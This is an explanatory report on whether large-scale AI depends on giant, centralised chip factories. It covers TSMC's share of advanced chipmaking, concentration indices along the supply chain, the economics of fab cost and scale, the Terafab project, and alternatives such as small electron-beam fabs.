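# Does large-scale AI depend on giant, centralised chip factories, and does that make it fragile or easier to control?

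## How AI chips are made, and by whom

Large AI systems run on AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running such systems, each with its own memory alongside. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying very large tables of numbers. An accelerator does many of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium. A large data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

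These three companies design their chips and have a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, make them. For nearly all leading accelerators, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The newest chip factories, or fabs, cost tens of billions of dollars each, and most of TSMC's are in Taiwan. Just as few companies supply the memory and some of the machines inside the fabs.

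Some people fear that a single earthquake or war could cut off the world's supply of AI chips. Others see an opportunity in the small number of suppliers, because it gives governments a rare physical means of applying rules to AI. A third group argues that AI systems will keep needing people as long as their hardware takes so much skilled human work to make. All three views assume that large-scale AI depends on giant, centralised chip factories. How far that is true depends on what happens inside the factories and how much of the work happens elsewhere.

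### From a design to a finished wafer

The first step in making an accelerator is design, and the companies that do it are mostly American. Nvidia and AMD sell their chips to any customer the law allows. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs gets outside help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the flow of parts into AI chips. All of these companies use specialised design software, and three suppliers dominate that market: Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and a division of Germany's Siemens. Design takes so long that TSMC sees its customers' product plans several years ahead.

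The foundry then turns the design into a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Light blurs and bends at this scale, so engineers compute mask shapes that differ from the pattern they want on the silicon. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported using AI hardware to speed up some of these computations 40 to 60 times. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) describes this result but adds that there has been no comparable speedup in the physical work that follows.

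That work starts with a wafer, a polished 12-inch disc of very pure silicon. Five firms supply about 90 per cent of the world's wafers, and the two largest, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese. Inside the fab, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and project the mask's pattern onto it, a step called lithography. Chemicals wash away part of the film, etching cuts the pattern into the material underneath, and deposition lays down a new layer, nanometres thick. The cycle then repeats with the next mask, building first the transistors and then the many levels of wiring above them. An advanced chip goes through dozens of these cycles, and a flaw in any layer can ruin it.

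The finest layers need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines. The other tools come mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Chipmakers name each generation of this technology, or process node, in nanometres: 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and now 2nm. The names once referred to the size of a feature on the chip but no longer correspond to any single measurement. Chips made at 7nm or below count as advanced. All the Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators that Epoch AI tracked through 2025 used TSMC's 5nm or 3nm process families. Analysts commonly credit TSMC with about 90 per cent of the world's advanced capacity. Epoch AI suspects this figure includes some older 7nm lines, and uses a range of 85 to 95 per cent for 5nm and below. Samsung and Intel account for most of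 the rest.

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, said a wafer spends about 12 weeks in the fab on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. *Between Spark and Silicon* repeats those figures as a rough guide, and they may well have changed since. Wafers spend most of that time waiting for machines, as the engineering website EmbeddedRelated explains. An owner could shorten the queues by letting machines stand idle more often, but the machines are too expensive for that to be worthwhile.

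Once the wafer is finished, technicians test its chips electrically and a precision saw cuts them apart, which together take one to four weeks. The share of chips that work is called the yield. A 12-inch wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator chips, and Epoch AI puts the price of a 3nm wafer of that size at around $20,000.

### Memory, packaging and assembly

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside it, to supply data fast enough. Three firms make all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They make it in their own fabs while TSMC makes the processor, so memory adds little to the production time unless it is in short supply.

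Memory for AI chips is in short supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three makers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. This is partly because each new accelerator carries more memory than the last. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. Epoch AI also estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up 63 per cent of what the four big American designers spent on chip components. Packaging made up 15 per cent, and the logic chip, which TSMC makes, 13 or 14 per cent.

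Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the two sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense, short wiring between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit in enough connections. A failure at this stage is expensive because it can destroy a good processor and good memory together. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks, and TSMC does roughly 90 per cent of the work. TSMC has also expanded packaging capacity quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI.

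Other companies then mount the finished accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists Nvidia's main partners from the company's annual report. Besides TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers, they include the contract manufacturers Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. This end of the chain involves far more firms and places. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes it as hard to trace, with work spread across Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. The data centre operators come last, and the most important are the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

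An advanced processor spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, one to four in testing and cutting, and about eight in packaging and final test, which adds up to 23 to 32 weeks. An accelerator finished in mid-December therefore began as a bare wafer between early May and early July. The trade association ECIA gives a similar upper end for chips in general, which it says take 12 weeks on average and can take more than six months.

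All of this assumes that the fab exists and the process works. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing the technology for a new node, building the capacity and bringing it up to volume now takes five to seven years. A working fab can replace a lost batch of chips within months, but replacing a lost fab or establishing a new competitor takes years.

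### How concentrated each step is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), here called the concentration index. It is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. Squaring makes big shares count for much more than small ones. A market with a single supplier scores 100² = 10,000.

TSMC has about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which gives an index of 90² = 8,100. The published index leaves out the remaining 10 per cent because the source does not split it between firms. If one rival held all of it, the index would rise by only 10² = 100, to 8,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same result, in this case 1.2. American competition authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

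Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this measure to the whole chain, from mining to AI models. The table gives the main values and, calculated from each, the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equal suppliers | Basis of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 | Traffic on one platform, July 2026 |
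| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Analysts' estimates |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 | 4.9 | Analysts' estimates |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 | Analysts' estimates |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | Analysts' estimates |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 | US government statistics |
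| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 | Only one maker exists |

The companies that build AI models and run the clouds, which are the ones the public argues about, do seem to face more competition than their suppliers. Akimitsu concludes that competition law can do little about the worst cases of market concentration, since a US merger review cannot create a competitor to ASML.

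The individual numbers are less reliable. Four of the seven rest on market analysts' estimates of how much each company sells, which change from quarter to quarter. The figure for AI models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service software developers use to send requests to many different models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. The true index could be much higher.

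Gallium's index counts countries, whereas ASML's counts firms. The two scores are nearly identical, but gallium's reflects reliance on a state that can restrict exports, while ASML's reflects everybody's reliance on one company's production system. Gallium is also used mainly in power, radio and optical components. An accelerator's processor is made of silicon, so a gallium shortage would affect the equipment around the chip more than the chip itself.

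The supply chain seems to have several chokepoints, which are steps with one or very few suppliers and no ready substitute. Concentration does not rise evenly towards the raw materials, though Akimitsu calls the rise steady. Copper mining is further up the chain than any step in chipmaking, but it scores only 1,206 for concentration.

Akimitsu's data include no concentration index for manufacturing the most advanced processors, the step that most of the argument is about. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at 85 to 95 per cent, which gives a rough index of at least 7,225 at the low end and at least 9,025 at the high end, similar to that for packaging. Akimitsu does report that 92 per cent of leading-edge processor manufacturing is in Taiwan, but that figure comes from a 2021 source, before TSMC began production in Arizona, and is best treated as an upper bound.

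A high index also doesn't show how a chokepoint would do harm. Akimitsu addresses this by looking at cost. When the price of an input rises by 1 per cent, the cost of the product rises by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of the total cost. If a mineral accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip, its price could go up tenfold and the chip would cost less than 1 per cent more. But if the mineral were unavailable at any price, the chip could not be made. For most of the materials in AI hardware, losing the supply is therefore a much greater danger than a rise in price.

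TSMC's accounts show that its business now depends heavily on this kind of work. In the third quarter of 2026, advanced chips made up 79 per cent of its wafer revenue, up from 77 per cent the quarter before, and high-performance computing made up 68 per cent of its total sales, up from 66 per cent. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, which reports these figures, notes that high-performance computing is a wider category than AI.

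How much wider is hard to say, but the 68 per cent is certainly no measure of the factory space that accelerators occupy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity for accelerators in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, personal computers, networking equipment and much else. The same four took 80 per cent or more of the advanced packaging. When AI companies wanted more processors, then, they could outbid a phone maker for existing capacity, and when they wanted more packaging or memory they had to wait for someone to build it. That cushion is shrinking as new accelerators move to 3nm. By April 2026 

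the largest technology companies were fighting over 3nm capacity, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).

### Three claims in one question

The idea that large-scale AI depends on giant, centralised chip factories combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that making the chips takes huge amounts of capital, that production has to be concentrated in a few companies or places, and that somebody manages the whole process centrally.

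Chipmakers now invest vast sums in advanced chips. TSMC alone has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion in capital spending for 2026. It is an open question whether this scale of investment is necessary for physical and economic reasons, or whether smaller fabs or other kinds of hardware could do the same job for less.

Concentration does not simply follow from cost. Memory fabs are also enormously expensive, yet three competing companies run them. Gallium is fairly cheap to produce, yet China has a near-monopoly on it. Producers recover it as a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and an existing refinery needs only some extra equipment to do so. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu recounts that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up production when cheaper Chinese metal arrived.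 The fact that one supplier has a market is therefore weak evidence that no other could supply it.

Chip production is centrally managed inside a fab, but mostly not outside it. In its fabs, TSMC decides which wafer goes to which machine and when, because hundreds of steps must be done correctly and in order. TSMC also plans beyond the fab to some extent, working out future capacity with its customers and their own customers (mainly cloud companies) and preparing with its toolmakers well in advance.

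But TSMC cannot order SK Hynix to build a memory plant, and the events of the last few years suggest that nobody plans the supply chain as a whole. Packaging limited the supply of accelerators in late 2024 and early 2025, and after TSMC expanded it, memory became the limit. Meanwhile, the US had tightened its export controls, cutting off sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, where Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. Epoch AI notes that memory grew so scarce that some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines to go in them. Because no single company controls the chain, a government that wants to steer AI through its chips has to act on particular companies at particular steps.

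## The case that large-scale AI needs giant factories

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen considered whether governments could slow progress in computing by regulating chip factories, or fabs. (Moore's law is the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.) Branwen raised the obvious objection that, if fabs are big only because big ones are a little cheaper, regulation would push chipmakers into smaller, scattered plants and chips would keep improving much as before.

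Branwen's "scale thesis" is that chipmakers will keep centralising for as long as they can because the savings from size are far too large to give up, and that splitting up production would raise prices and slow the arrival of better processors. One reason is that a fab has enormous fixed costs, which its owner needs to spread over as many chips as possible. The other is that chipmakers learn by producing, so whoever makes the most chips tends to improve fastest.

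### What a fab costs

Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises by about 19 per cent a year. Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, described the trend and credited it to Arthur Rock, an early investor in the company.

The table compares the prices of new fabs with those expected under Rock's law, starting from 1998. The prices up to 2017 come from Branwen's collection and are not adjusted for inflation. The last price is based on TSMC's July 2026 announcement of another $100 billion for "four or more" plants in Arizona, which averages at most $25 billion per plant.

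| Year | Price of a leading fab | Price under Rock's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| 2017 | $14–18 billion (estimate for 5nm) | $40 billion |
| 2026 | about $25 billion | $192 billion |

Some of TSMC's four or more plants will do packaging, which needs less equipment, so a fab for processors may well cost more than the average plant. *The Globalized Industry*, an online history of chipmaking, puts the cost of recent Samsung and TSMC fabs at $25–30 billion each.

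Since 1998, the price of a fab has doubled about every seven years instead of every four. Around 2000 it hardly rose at all. A 2003 article by Ross, which Branwen quotes, noted that a fab should have cost $10 billion by then. The market research firm VLSI Research put the actual figure at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Chipmakers were instead getting more out of each fab. They had roughly doubled the flow of wafers, from 20 an hour in the early 1990s to between 40 and 50.

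VLSI's own analyst later rejected the idea of runaway costs. In *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, Hutcheson (2010) argued that people who quote the price of a fab overlook how many wafers it produces. Toshiba had just announced an $8.5 billion memory fab that was to process 240,000 wafers a month. That came to $3.5 billion per 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity, about what memory makers had been paying for ten years. By Hutcheson's count, the write-off per wafer had stayed flat for 20 years.

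Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, nevertheless found that the investment needed for a leading-edge fab had risen by 11 per cent a year over 25 years, mostly because of lithography. At that rate, it doubles every six or seven years. Both findings can be right because Hutcheson measures dollars per wafer, while Thompson and Spanuth measure dollars per fab. Rock's law looks wrong as a forecast, but a company entering the business needs more than ten times as much money as in 1998 and has to sell very many wafers to earn it back.

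### Spreading the cost

Companies write off the cost of a fab over several years, and most of that cost is machinery. New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies* describes the write-off on equipment as the largest manufacturing cost in a production line's first five years. Suppose that a fab costs $25 billion, that its owner writes it off over five years (60 months), and that it produces 50,000 wafers a month:

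$25 billion ÷ (50,000 × 60) = $25 billion ÷ 3 million ≈ $8,300 per wafer

If the same fab produced only 5,000 wafers a month, its capital cost would come to about $83,000 per wafer. A 3nm wafer sells for around $20,000, so the owner would lose about $63,000 on each one before paying for staff, chemicals or electricity.

The same arithmetic applies to single machines. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an EUV lithography machine, which costs $225 million, can produce more than $650 million worth of finished wafers in a year. It adds that those wafers also require many other machines and materials, so the profit is much smaller than the difference. Spread over five years, the machine costs $45 million a year, or 7 cents per dollar of wafers. If it produced a tenth as much, it would cost 69 cents per dollar of wafers.

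Cheap labour does little to help a small producer. Brown and Linden, whose 2005 study Branwen quotes, found that labour made up about 16 per cent of costs in American fabs using 8-inch wafers and less than 10 per cent in newer ones using 12-inch wafers. The larger wafers also exploited scale. A 12-inch wafer holds about twice as many chips as an 8-inch one, but according to New Electronics, the cost of running a line rose by much less.

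Few chip designers could fill a $25 billion fab by themselves, and the foundry business grew up partly to solve that problem. *Semiconductors: Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes Albrecht, Manne, Teece and Zúñiga, who explain that a foundry keeps its machines running by pooling orders from many customers whose busy periods fall at different times, and divides the cost of research among them. Nvidia could therefore use technology that only giants like Intel could once afford. Both sides also take on risk, because the foundry commits its money years before demand is known.

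The number of companies that can make the most advanced chips has fallen sharply. Thompson and Spanuth counted 25 manufacturers with a leading-edge fab in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016, and one of the four, GlobalFoundries, then gave up on the next node. They attribute the decline to fixed costs, including the development of each new process, which were growing by about 13 per cent a year while the chip market grew by 5 per cent. The survivors could pay for the difference only by taking over the customers of companies that dropped out, which added about 14 per cent a year to the average survivor's market share.

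Thompson and Spanuth projected that if this went on, the market would have room for only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They took this as a sign that the trend would have to break, and so far it partly has. Samsung and Intel still make advanced chips, though far fewer than TSMC, and the market has grown much faster than 5 per cent a year. TSMC alone expects its sales to rise by 44 per cent in 2026. The number of giant fabs the world can support depends on how many chips people buy, so the AI boom has made room for more.

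### Learning and yield

Branwen's other mechanism is the experience curve. In many industries the cost of making something falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling, a company that had made eight times as many chips as its rival (three doublings) would have 51 per cent of the rival's costs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Branwen cites evidence from Korean chipmaking and a study by Nagy and colleagues that found such curves for about 60 products and technologies.

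Quality can improve with volume as well. Branwen retells a story from the 1940s about the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, one of the first modern computers. Its engineers could use special vacuum tubes, sold at a premium for their long life, or the 6J6, an ordinary tube that factories had made in huge numbers during the war. They tested 80 of the ordinary tubes on a vibrating rack for 3,000 hours, and only six failed. The 6J6 filled 1,979 of the machine's 3,474 tube positions. Julian Bigelow, one of the engineers, concluded that the expensive tubes were often less reliable because their makers produced them in small lots.

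In a chip fab, much of the learning shows up in the yield. The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a chip. The average number of defects on a chip is then its area times the number of defects per square centimetre, and the chance of having none is

yield = exp(−chip area × defect density)

where exp is the exponential function. Take a large AI processor of 8 square centimetres and a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The yield is exp(−0.8), or 45 per cent. If engineers halve the number of defects, it rises to exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent, and the fab gets half as many good chips again from the same wafers and machines. Real yields are usually better than this, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits, but large chips do suffer most from a dirty process, and AI processors are among the largest chips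 anyone makes.

These gains add up over time. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) put the long-run improvement in yield at 4 to 5 per cent a year. That was a sizeable part of the industry's productivity growth, though nearly half of that growth came from shrinking the features on the chip.

Engineers inspect wafers and trace defects to particular machines and steps. A company that processes ten times as many wafers sees a rare fault about ten times as often. If production were split among ten companies, each would have to find the cause itself, whereas ten fabs with the same owner could share it. Much of the know-how is unwritten, however, and hard to pass on.

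TSMC's accounts give some idea of what it costs to start low on the learning curve. The company expects the rapid expansion of its new 2nm process to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, in the second half of 2026. This is partly because it is writing off the cost of new machines that are not yet producing much. It expects its growing number of overseas fabs to take off 2 to 3 points at first and 3 to 4 later. Those fabs make only a minority of its wafers, so the extra cost per overseas wafer must be considerably higher than the company-wide figure suggests. Still, a company with a gross margin of about 66 per cent can easily afford it. Spreading production across several countries seems to be much cheaper than spreading it across several companies that each have to learn the process alone.

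### What investors choose

Investors in chipmaking are mostly betting on scale. In July 2026 TSMC raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it left the budget there in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Between 70 and 80 per cent of the money is for advanced processes. Market Business News reports that TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September. To reach its target, it has to spend at least $19 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the third.

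TSMC's capital budget is about 35 per cent of the sales it expects this year. The company typically spends 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue this way, according to Conversable Economist. The budget will probably keep growing. *台积电法说会* (Zhang 张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October call with analysts, lists forecasts of $75 billion to $90 billion for 2027.

TSMC is spreading all this across many plants, however. Zhang reports nearly 25 construction projects under way, with 13 plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. If the cost per wafer kept falling as a fab grew, TSMC would presumably build fewer, larger ones. Its plans suggest that once a fab reaches an efficient size, the company builds another.

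Terafab is a better test of whether large-scale AI needs giant fabs than a plant from an established manufacturer, which might build them simply because it always has. Terafab is a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, which are new to chipmaking and were unhappy with what their suppliers could offer. SpaceX expects the two companies to need more chips than the whole world can supply, and described this "looming gulf" as the main reason for the project, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk's Tesla, SpaceX Confirm $16.8 Billion 'Terafab' Chip Plant*.

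Musk's companies responded by planning a plant larger than any existing fab. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* describes a site of 100 million square feet that will make processors and memory and package them under one roof. The first phase is expected to cost more than $16.8 billion, and construction began in October 2026, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* The total could reach $119 billion if the project goes to its maximum of four phases.

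Terafab's schedule is tight. It is due to make its first test chip around May or June 2027 and to reach volume production in the second half of 2028. Musk has called these dates "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on them. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* points out that a leading-edge fab usually takes three years or more to get from planning to volume production, and that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has experience of making chips. Intel is a partner and may supply the manufacturing process for the processors. Nobody has disclosed a process for the memory, which is to take up 70 per cent of the wafers.

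The longer-term figures don't fit together well either. Terafab has reportedly told equipment makers that it wants to produce a million wafers a month after 2032, more than 300,000 of them for processors. At $25 billion for every 50,000 wafers a month, the processor lines alone would cost $150 billion, more than the $119 billion maximum for the whole site. Either Musk expects to build far more cheaply than TSMC does, or the $119 billion would pay for only part of the plan. He does hope to build more cheaply. In *馬斯克開金口 Terafab明年6月試產首顆測試晶片*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, he argues that existing chipmakers avoid risk because they have so much capital at stake, and that a company willing to take risks and iterate quickly could end up with a more efficient process, though he calls this a hypothesis.

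Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* that TSMC is also in talks about Terafab, but will take part only if it runs the fab. Musk at first insisted that his own companies would build and run it, but by November he was reportedly softening, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Jumps Overnight*. Musk can evidently raise the money to build the plant, yet the two sides have still argued over who runs it, which suggests that operating skill is at least as scarce as capital.

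Terafab is modest evidence for the scale thesis. It shows that a well-funded outsider with every reason to look for an alternative still thought a giant fab was the best bet. But anyone who expects to need that many chips will plan a lot of factory space, whether or not large fabs are more efficient. Public money also makes the choice easier. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports a state tax break of $1.66 billion and a full exemption from county property tax in return for fixed annual payments. If Terafab succeeds, it will add another giant fab but slightly reduce the world's dependence on TSMC.

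### How far the argument reaches

Branwen makes a good case that giant fabs are the cheapest way to produce advanced chips. Showing that nothing else could work is harder, and the cost-per-wafer example makes small-scale production look worse than it has to be, because it uses a $25 billion fab running at a tenth of its capacity. A fab designed for 5,000 wafers a month would cost less to build. If it cost $2.5 billion, the write-off per wafer would be about $8,300, the same as in the giant fab at full capacity. At $5 billion it would be about $16,700, and at $10 billion about $33,300. Branwen's figures are all for large fabs, so they don't show which of these estimates is closest.

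Hutcheson's example suggests that the savings from scale run out at some point. Toshiba's fab had more than twice the capacity of a standard memory fab and cost about the same per wafer. The example doesn't cover fabs much smaller than the standard one, where the price of individual machines starts to matter. If an EUV machine can produce $650 million of wafers a year at $20,000 each, it can handle about 2,700 a month. A smaller fab would leave its most expensive machine idle part of the time, and a fab with only one EUV machine would have to stop whenever that machine broke down. This minimum is still far below 50,000 wafers a month, and cheaper machines, such as the X-ray lithography tool that the start-up Substrate is developing, would lower it further.

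A chipmaker's overall size seems to matter more than the size of each fab. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC spent about 32 cents of each dollar of revenue on production and 8 cents on operating expenses, which include research. A rival whose production costs were twice as high could charge the same prices and still have 35 cents left after production costs. But if it had a tenth of TSMC's sales and tried to match TSMC's operating expenses, they would take 78 cents of each dollar and leave it with a heavy loss. A follower could spend less by licensing a process or staying a generation behind, as many chipmakers do. But a company competing at the leading edge needs very large sales, even if its individual fabs are small.

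In July, when an analyst asked about competition, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, named technology, manufacturing and customer trust as the fundamentals. He said government support and a lot of money were welcome but less important, and he didn't mention size. A market leader could be expected to say this, but it fits the recent history of Samsung and Intel, which have both fallen behind despite having enormous fabs and plenty of capital.

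AI companies could also pay much more for their processors, which account for only about 14 per cent of the cost of an accelerator's components. If they had to buy wafers from the nearly empty fab at an extra $75,000 each, the price of a wafer would almost quintuple, but an accelerator's components would cost only about 50 per cent more, provided that memory and packaging prices stayed the same. AI companies would buy fewer accelerators, but the increase would hardly end large-scale AI.

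Phone makers are much less able than AI companies to absorb higher wafer prices. They and other customers have so far bought most of the leading-edge wafers and helped to pay for the fabs. If splitting up production made wafers much more expensive, many of these customers would probably stay on older nodes, and AI companies would have to cover more of the cost of each new process.

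## The case that small fabs or different hardware could do the job

All of these costs come from one way of making chips. A machine shines light through a mask onto thousands of large wafers, one after another, and the resulting chips are supposed to behave identically. The start-up Fab2 wants to get rid of the masks and the large wafers. Another start-up, Substrate, would keep the large fab but replace its most expensive machines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that the chips needn't behave identically.

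### Small fabs that write with electrons

Jim Keller, a well-known chip designer, and Sam Zeloof, who made working chips in the family garage as a teenager, founded Fab2 in 2022 as Atomic Semi. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, the company plans to manufacture small chip factories in Lockhart, Texas, along with every tool inside them, down to the pumps and valves. A customer would design a chip in a web browser and have a prototype within hours, whereas an advanced chip takes five months or more at a foundry.

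Keller's argument starts from the size of the machines. Xebec, a SemiWiki forum member, paraphrased an interview in which Keller said today's equipment moves 50 kilograms at over 100 miles an hour because it has to cover a 12-inch (300mm) wafer quickly. A machine that prints one small chip at a time doesn't need to move so much weight so fast, so it could be small and cheap. Branwen's experience curve might even work in Fab2's favour, because a company that built a thousand identical fabs would learn a lot about building them and could pass each improvement on to all its customers. Those customers would depend on a single supplier in Texas, though a fab they already owned would keep running if Fab2 closed.

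Fab2 is still a very small company for such a plan. It had about 84 employees in May 2026 and reportedly raised $15 million in 2023, in a round led by OpenAI's start-up fund. Its proof of concept is Zeloof's garage work, which produced features of about 300nm. An EUV machine prints features of 13nm, according to LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*. These are about 23 times smaller in each direction, so more than 500 times as many fit in the same area.

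Fab2 can probably close much of that gap, because it writes its patterns with a beam of electrons, and electron beams can draw extremely fine lines. LaPedus mentions a commercial machine that gets below 5nm. The harder problem is speed. A mask lets a machine print a whole pattern at once, while a beam has to draw it bit by bit. The light-sensitive film used in ordinary lithography has an electron-sensitive counterpart, which needs a certain electric charge on every square centimetre, called the dose. The time to deliver it is

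time = dose × area ÷ beam current

A 300mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre requires about 70,700 microcoulombs in total. A beam of 100 nanoamps delivers 0.1 microcoulombs a second, so it takes 707,000 seconds, or a little over eight days, to cover the wafer once. If the pattern fills only half the surface, one layer takes about four days, and there are dozens of layers.

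One of ASML's latest EUV machines can print 175 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* (2026). That is one every 21 seconds, about 34,000 times as fast as the single beam. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* prices such a machine at around $380 million. To print wafers as cheaply, each electron-beam machine would have to cost about $11,000, not counting floor space, electricity and staff. Mass production is the right way to lower the price, but $11,000 is very little for a precision instrument with its own vacuum chamber.

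### Smaller chips and more beams

Fab2 doesn't plan to cover whole wafers. The same beam takes only about 17 minutes to write each layer of a one-square-centimetre chip. It could write ten layers in under three hours, so the promise of quick prototypes is plausible if the other steps are just as fast.

AI processors are much larger. Writing one of 8 square centimetres would take 2.2 hours per layer, or 4.6 days for 50 layers. Making a million a year would take about 12,700 machines running continuously, even if every chip worked. The processors would also need high-bandwidth memory, which Fab2's customers would have to buy from the same three companies as everyone else.

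Engineers have long tried to speed up writing by using many beams at once. heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* reports that electron-beam chip production has been in development for more than 20 years and is still considered too slow for mass production. Writing time depends on the beams' combined current rather than their number. IMS, an Austrian company, describes a machine in *Our products* that has 262,144 beams but a total current of at most one microamp. At that maximum, which is only ten times the current in the example, writing would take about 20 hours instead of eight days.

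The Californian company Multibeam has a faster design for writing on wafers. Its new MBX machine has about 18 small electron columns that write side by side, and Multibeam's *Our Products* gives a typical speed of one or two wafers an hour for each writing chamber. Part of this speed comes from using slower electrons, which deposit more of their energy in the film and less in the wafer below, so the film needs fewer of them.

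But electrons arrive at random, so using fewer of them makes the pattern less reliable. A dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre puts about six electrons on each square nanometre, or 900 on a square 12nm wide. That number varies by roughly its square root, which is 30, or 3 per cent. At a tenth of the dose, the same square gets only 90 electrons and the variation is more than 10 per cent, enough to spoil some features. A square 50nm wide would get about 1,600 electrons at the lower dose, with a variation of 2.5 per cent. Lowering the dose can therefore save a lot of time on coarse patterns but not on the finest ones.

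Multibeam says the MBX can write features as small as 30nm when they are isolated and 50nm in dense patterns. The machine's error in aligning one layer with another can approach 30 per cent of the line width, or 9nm on a 30nm line, compared with about 0.9nm for ASML's best machines. LaPedus reports that Multibeam isn't aiming at the most advanced processors or memory, and quotes its president, Ken MacWilliams, as saying the company's markets "do not need EUV".

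SecureFoundry (2025), a Texan company that supplies the US government, announced a machine with 65,000 beams that can pattern a 100mm wafer in 15 minutes. A 300mm wafer has nine times the area, so patterning one at the same rate would take two and a quarter hours. The machine works best for nodes between 22nm and 65nm. An AI company could build accelerators from chips made at these nodes, but they would be much slower and use far more electricity than the accelerators it buys now.

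| Machine | Time for one layer on a 300mm wafer | Finest patterns | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single beam of 100 nanoamps | about 8 days | under 5nm on some machines | Research |
| SecureFoundry's 65,000 beams | about 2¼ hours (scaled up from 100mm) | 22nm node | Prototypes, defence |
| Multibeam's MBX | 30–60 minutes per chamber | 30nm isolated, 50nm dense | Packaging, photonics |
| ASML's High-NA EUV machine | about 21 seconds | 8nm | Advanced chips |

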